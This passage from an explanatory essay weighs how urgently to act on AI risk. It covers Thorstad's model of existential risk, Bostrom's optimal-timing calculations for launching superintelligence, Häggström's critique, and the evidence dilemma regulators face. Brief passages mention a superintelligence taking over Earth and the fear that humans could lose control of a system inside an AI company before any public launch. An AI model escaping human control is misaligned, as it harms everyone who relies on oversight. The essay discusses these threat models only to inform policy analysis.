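**(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v**

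If the risk is the same every century, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and the future it protects lasts five centuries on average, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but the future it protects lasts 50 centuries on average, so the gain is again half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century.

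This changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and then falls. The values are in centuries of human existence:

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
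| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying every day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person should put a lot of effort into surviving. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

He doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Technology created the dangers that worry people most, and future technology will probably be more powerful. He thinks humanity is unlikely to reduce the risk enough by becoming wiser, spending more on safety as it gets richer, or settling other planets. A few colonists on Mars, for example, probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

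But Thorstad leaves out an important possibility, that AI itself could end the dangerous period by helping people manage every other risk. If the arrival of AI is a single transition that humanity either survives or doesn't, the period could be short, and surviving it could be worth a great deal. Thorstad's low values are more plausible if companies keep building new and more dangerous systems for thousands of years. We can't work out which of these is true from a forecast of when the first such system will arrive.

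As he acknowledges, his model also does little to weaken the case for acting based on people alive today, so a risk as high as Hubinger's estimate would still be reason enough to act.

### Bostrom's risky operation

If superintelligence could cure diseases and slow ageing, delaying it would also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the common comparison, because about 170,000 people already die each day. A patient who waits may find a better surgeon but may also die before the operation.

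Bostrom counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%. This startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

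Waiting for safety research is usually a third option. Bostrom finds that the best delay is typically less than ten years, and that not waiting at all is often best when the risk is already low. The longest delays make sense when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because a short wait is enough if it is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

How long to wait depends heavily on whose interests count. For example, suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in AI risk outweighs the other harms of waiting.

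| Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | AI risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die | 3 years | 10% |
| 0.8% of people now alive die | 8 years | 3% |
| 0.1% chance that something else destroys humanity | 17 years | 0.5% |

The top row uses the death rate in Bostrom's basic model, which gives everyone a one-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year. That rate is too high for the next few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people die each year, because so many of them are young. Using the real rate more than doubles the best wait. The bottom row is for someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, so ordinary deaths don't limit how long to wait.

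Bostrom adds that a 3% discount rate favours waiting longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that impatient people want it sooner. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He also thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, basing the length of the pause on test results.

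That plan works only if there is a safe period between building the system and deploying it. Christiano and Kokotajlo fear that people could lose control of the system inside an AI company before any public launch, in which case the pause would come too late. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks his main points would still apply.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He also worries that politicians might take the paper as "a guide to policy worth taking literally", as he had worried about an older argument of Bostrom's. Bostrom doesn't present the paper as a policy guide. He says in his preface to the online version that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that choosing the best timeline would require considering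 other factors too. The paper does show that people who agree on both the size of the risk and the speed of safety research can still disagree by many years about when to launch superintelligence.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Governments have to make decisions before these questions are settled, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The 2025 edition of the report warned that after a sudden leap in capabilities, it might be impossible to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the same account of the dilemma.

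One way to approach it is to compare the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that AI becomes dangerous so soon that people have to act now. If acting now would work, it is worthwhile when

**p × cost of acting too late > (1 − p) × cost of acting too early**

If acting too late is 50 times as bad as acting too early, it makes sense to act if p is above about 2%. Someone who thinks p is 10% and someone who thinks it is 50% should then both act, despite their very different timelines. If acting now has only a one-in-five chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold rises to about 9%.

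Acting too early does more harm with some measures than with others. Unnecessary safety research wastes money and some talented people's time. Better security at AI companies would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. A pause in AI development is much riskier, and Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Research could move to less careful countries or into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. The same timeline might therefore justify heavy spending on security but not a pause.

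*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that researchers work on some risks now, without waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, and defer others until there is more evidence about the abilities those risks depend on. That evidence may show that a worry was unfounded or that it needs a different solution.

Rules for AI companies can work similarly. Some require extra safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others make developers show that a model is safe before they release it. When the evidence is unclear, a company can go ahead under the first kind of rule but has to wait under the second.

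Rules that respond to new evidence also need a margin for delay. METR's view that Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed a warning threshold appeared 16 weeks later. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about once in that time, so a regulator who expected a similar delay would have to set the trigger at least one doubling below the level considered dangerous. If the horizon doubled every seven months, a margin of about half a doubling would be enough.
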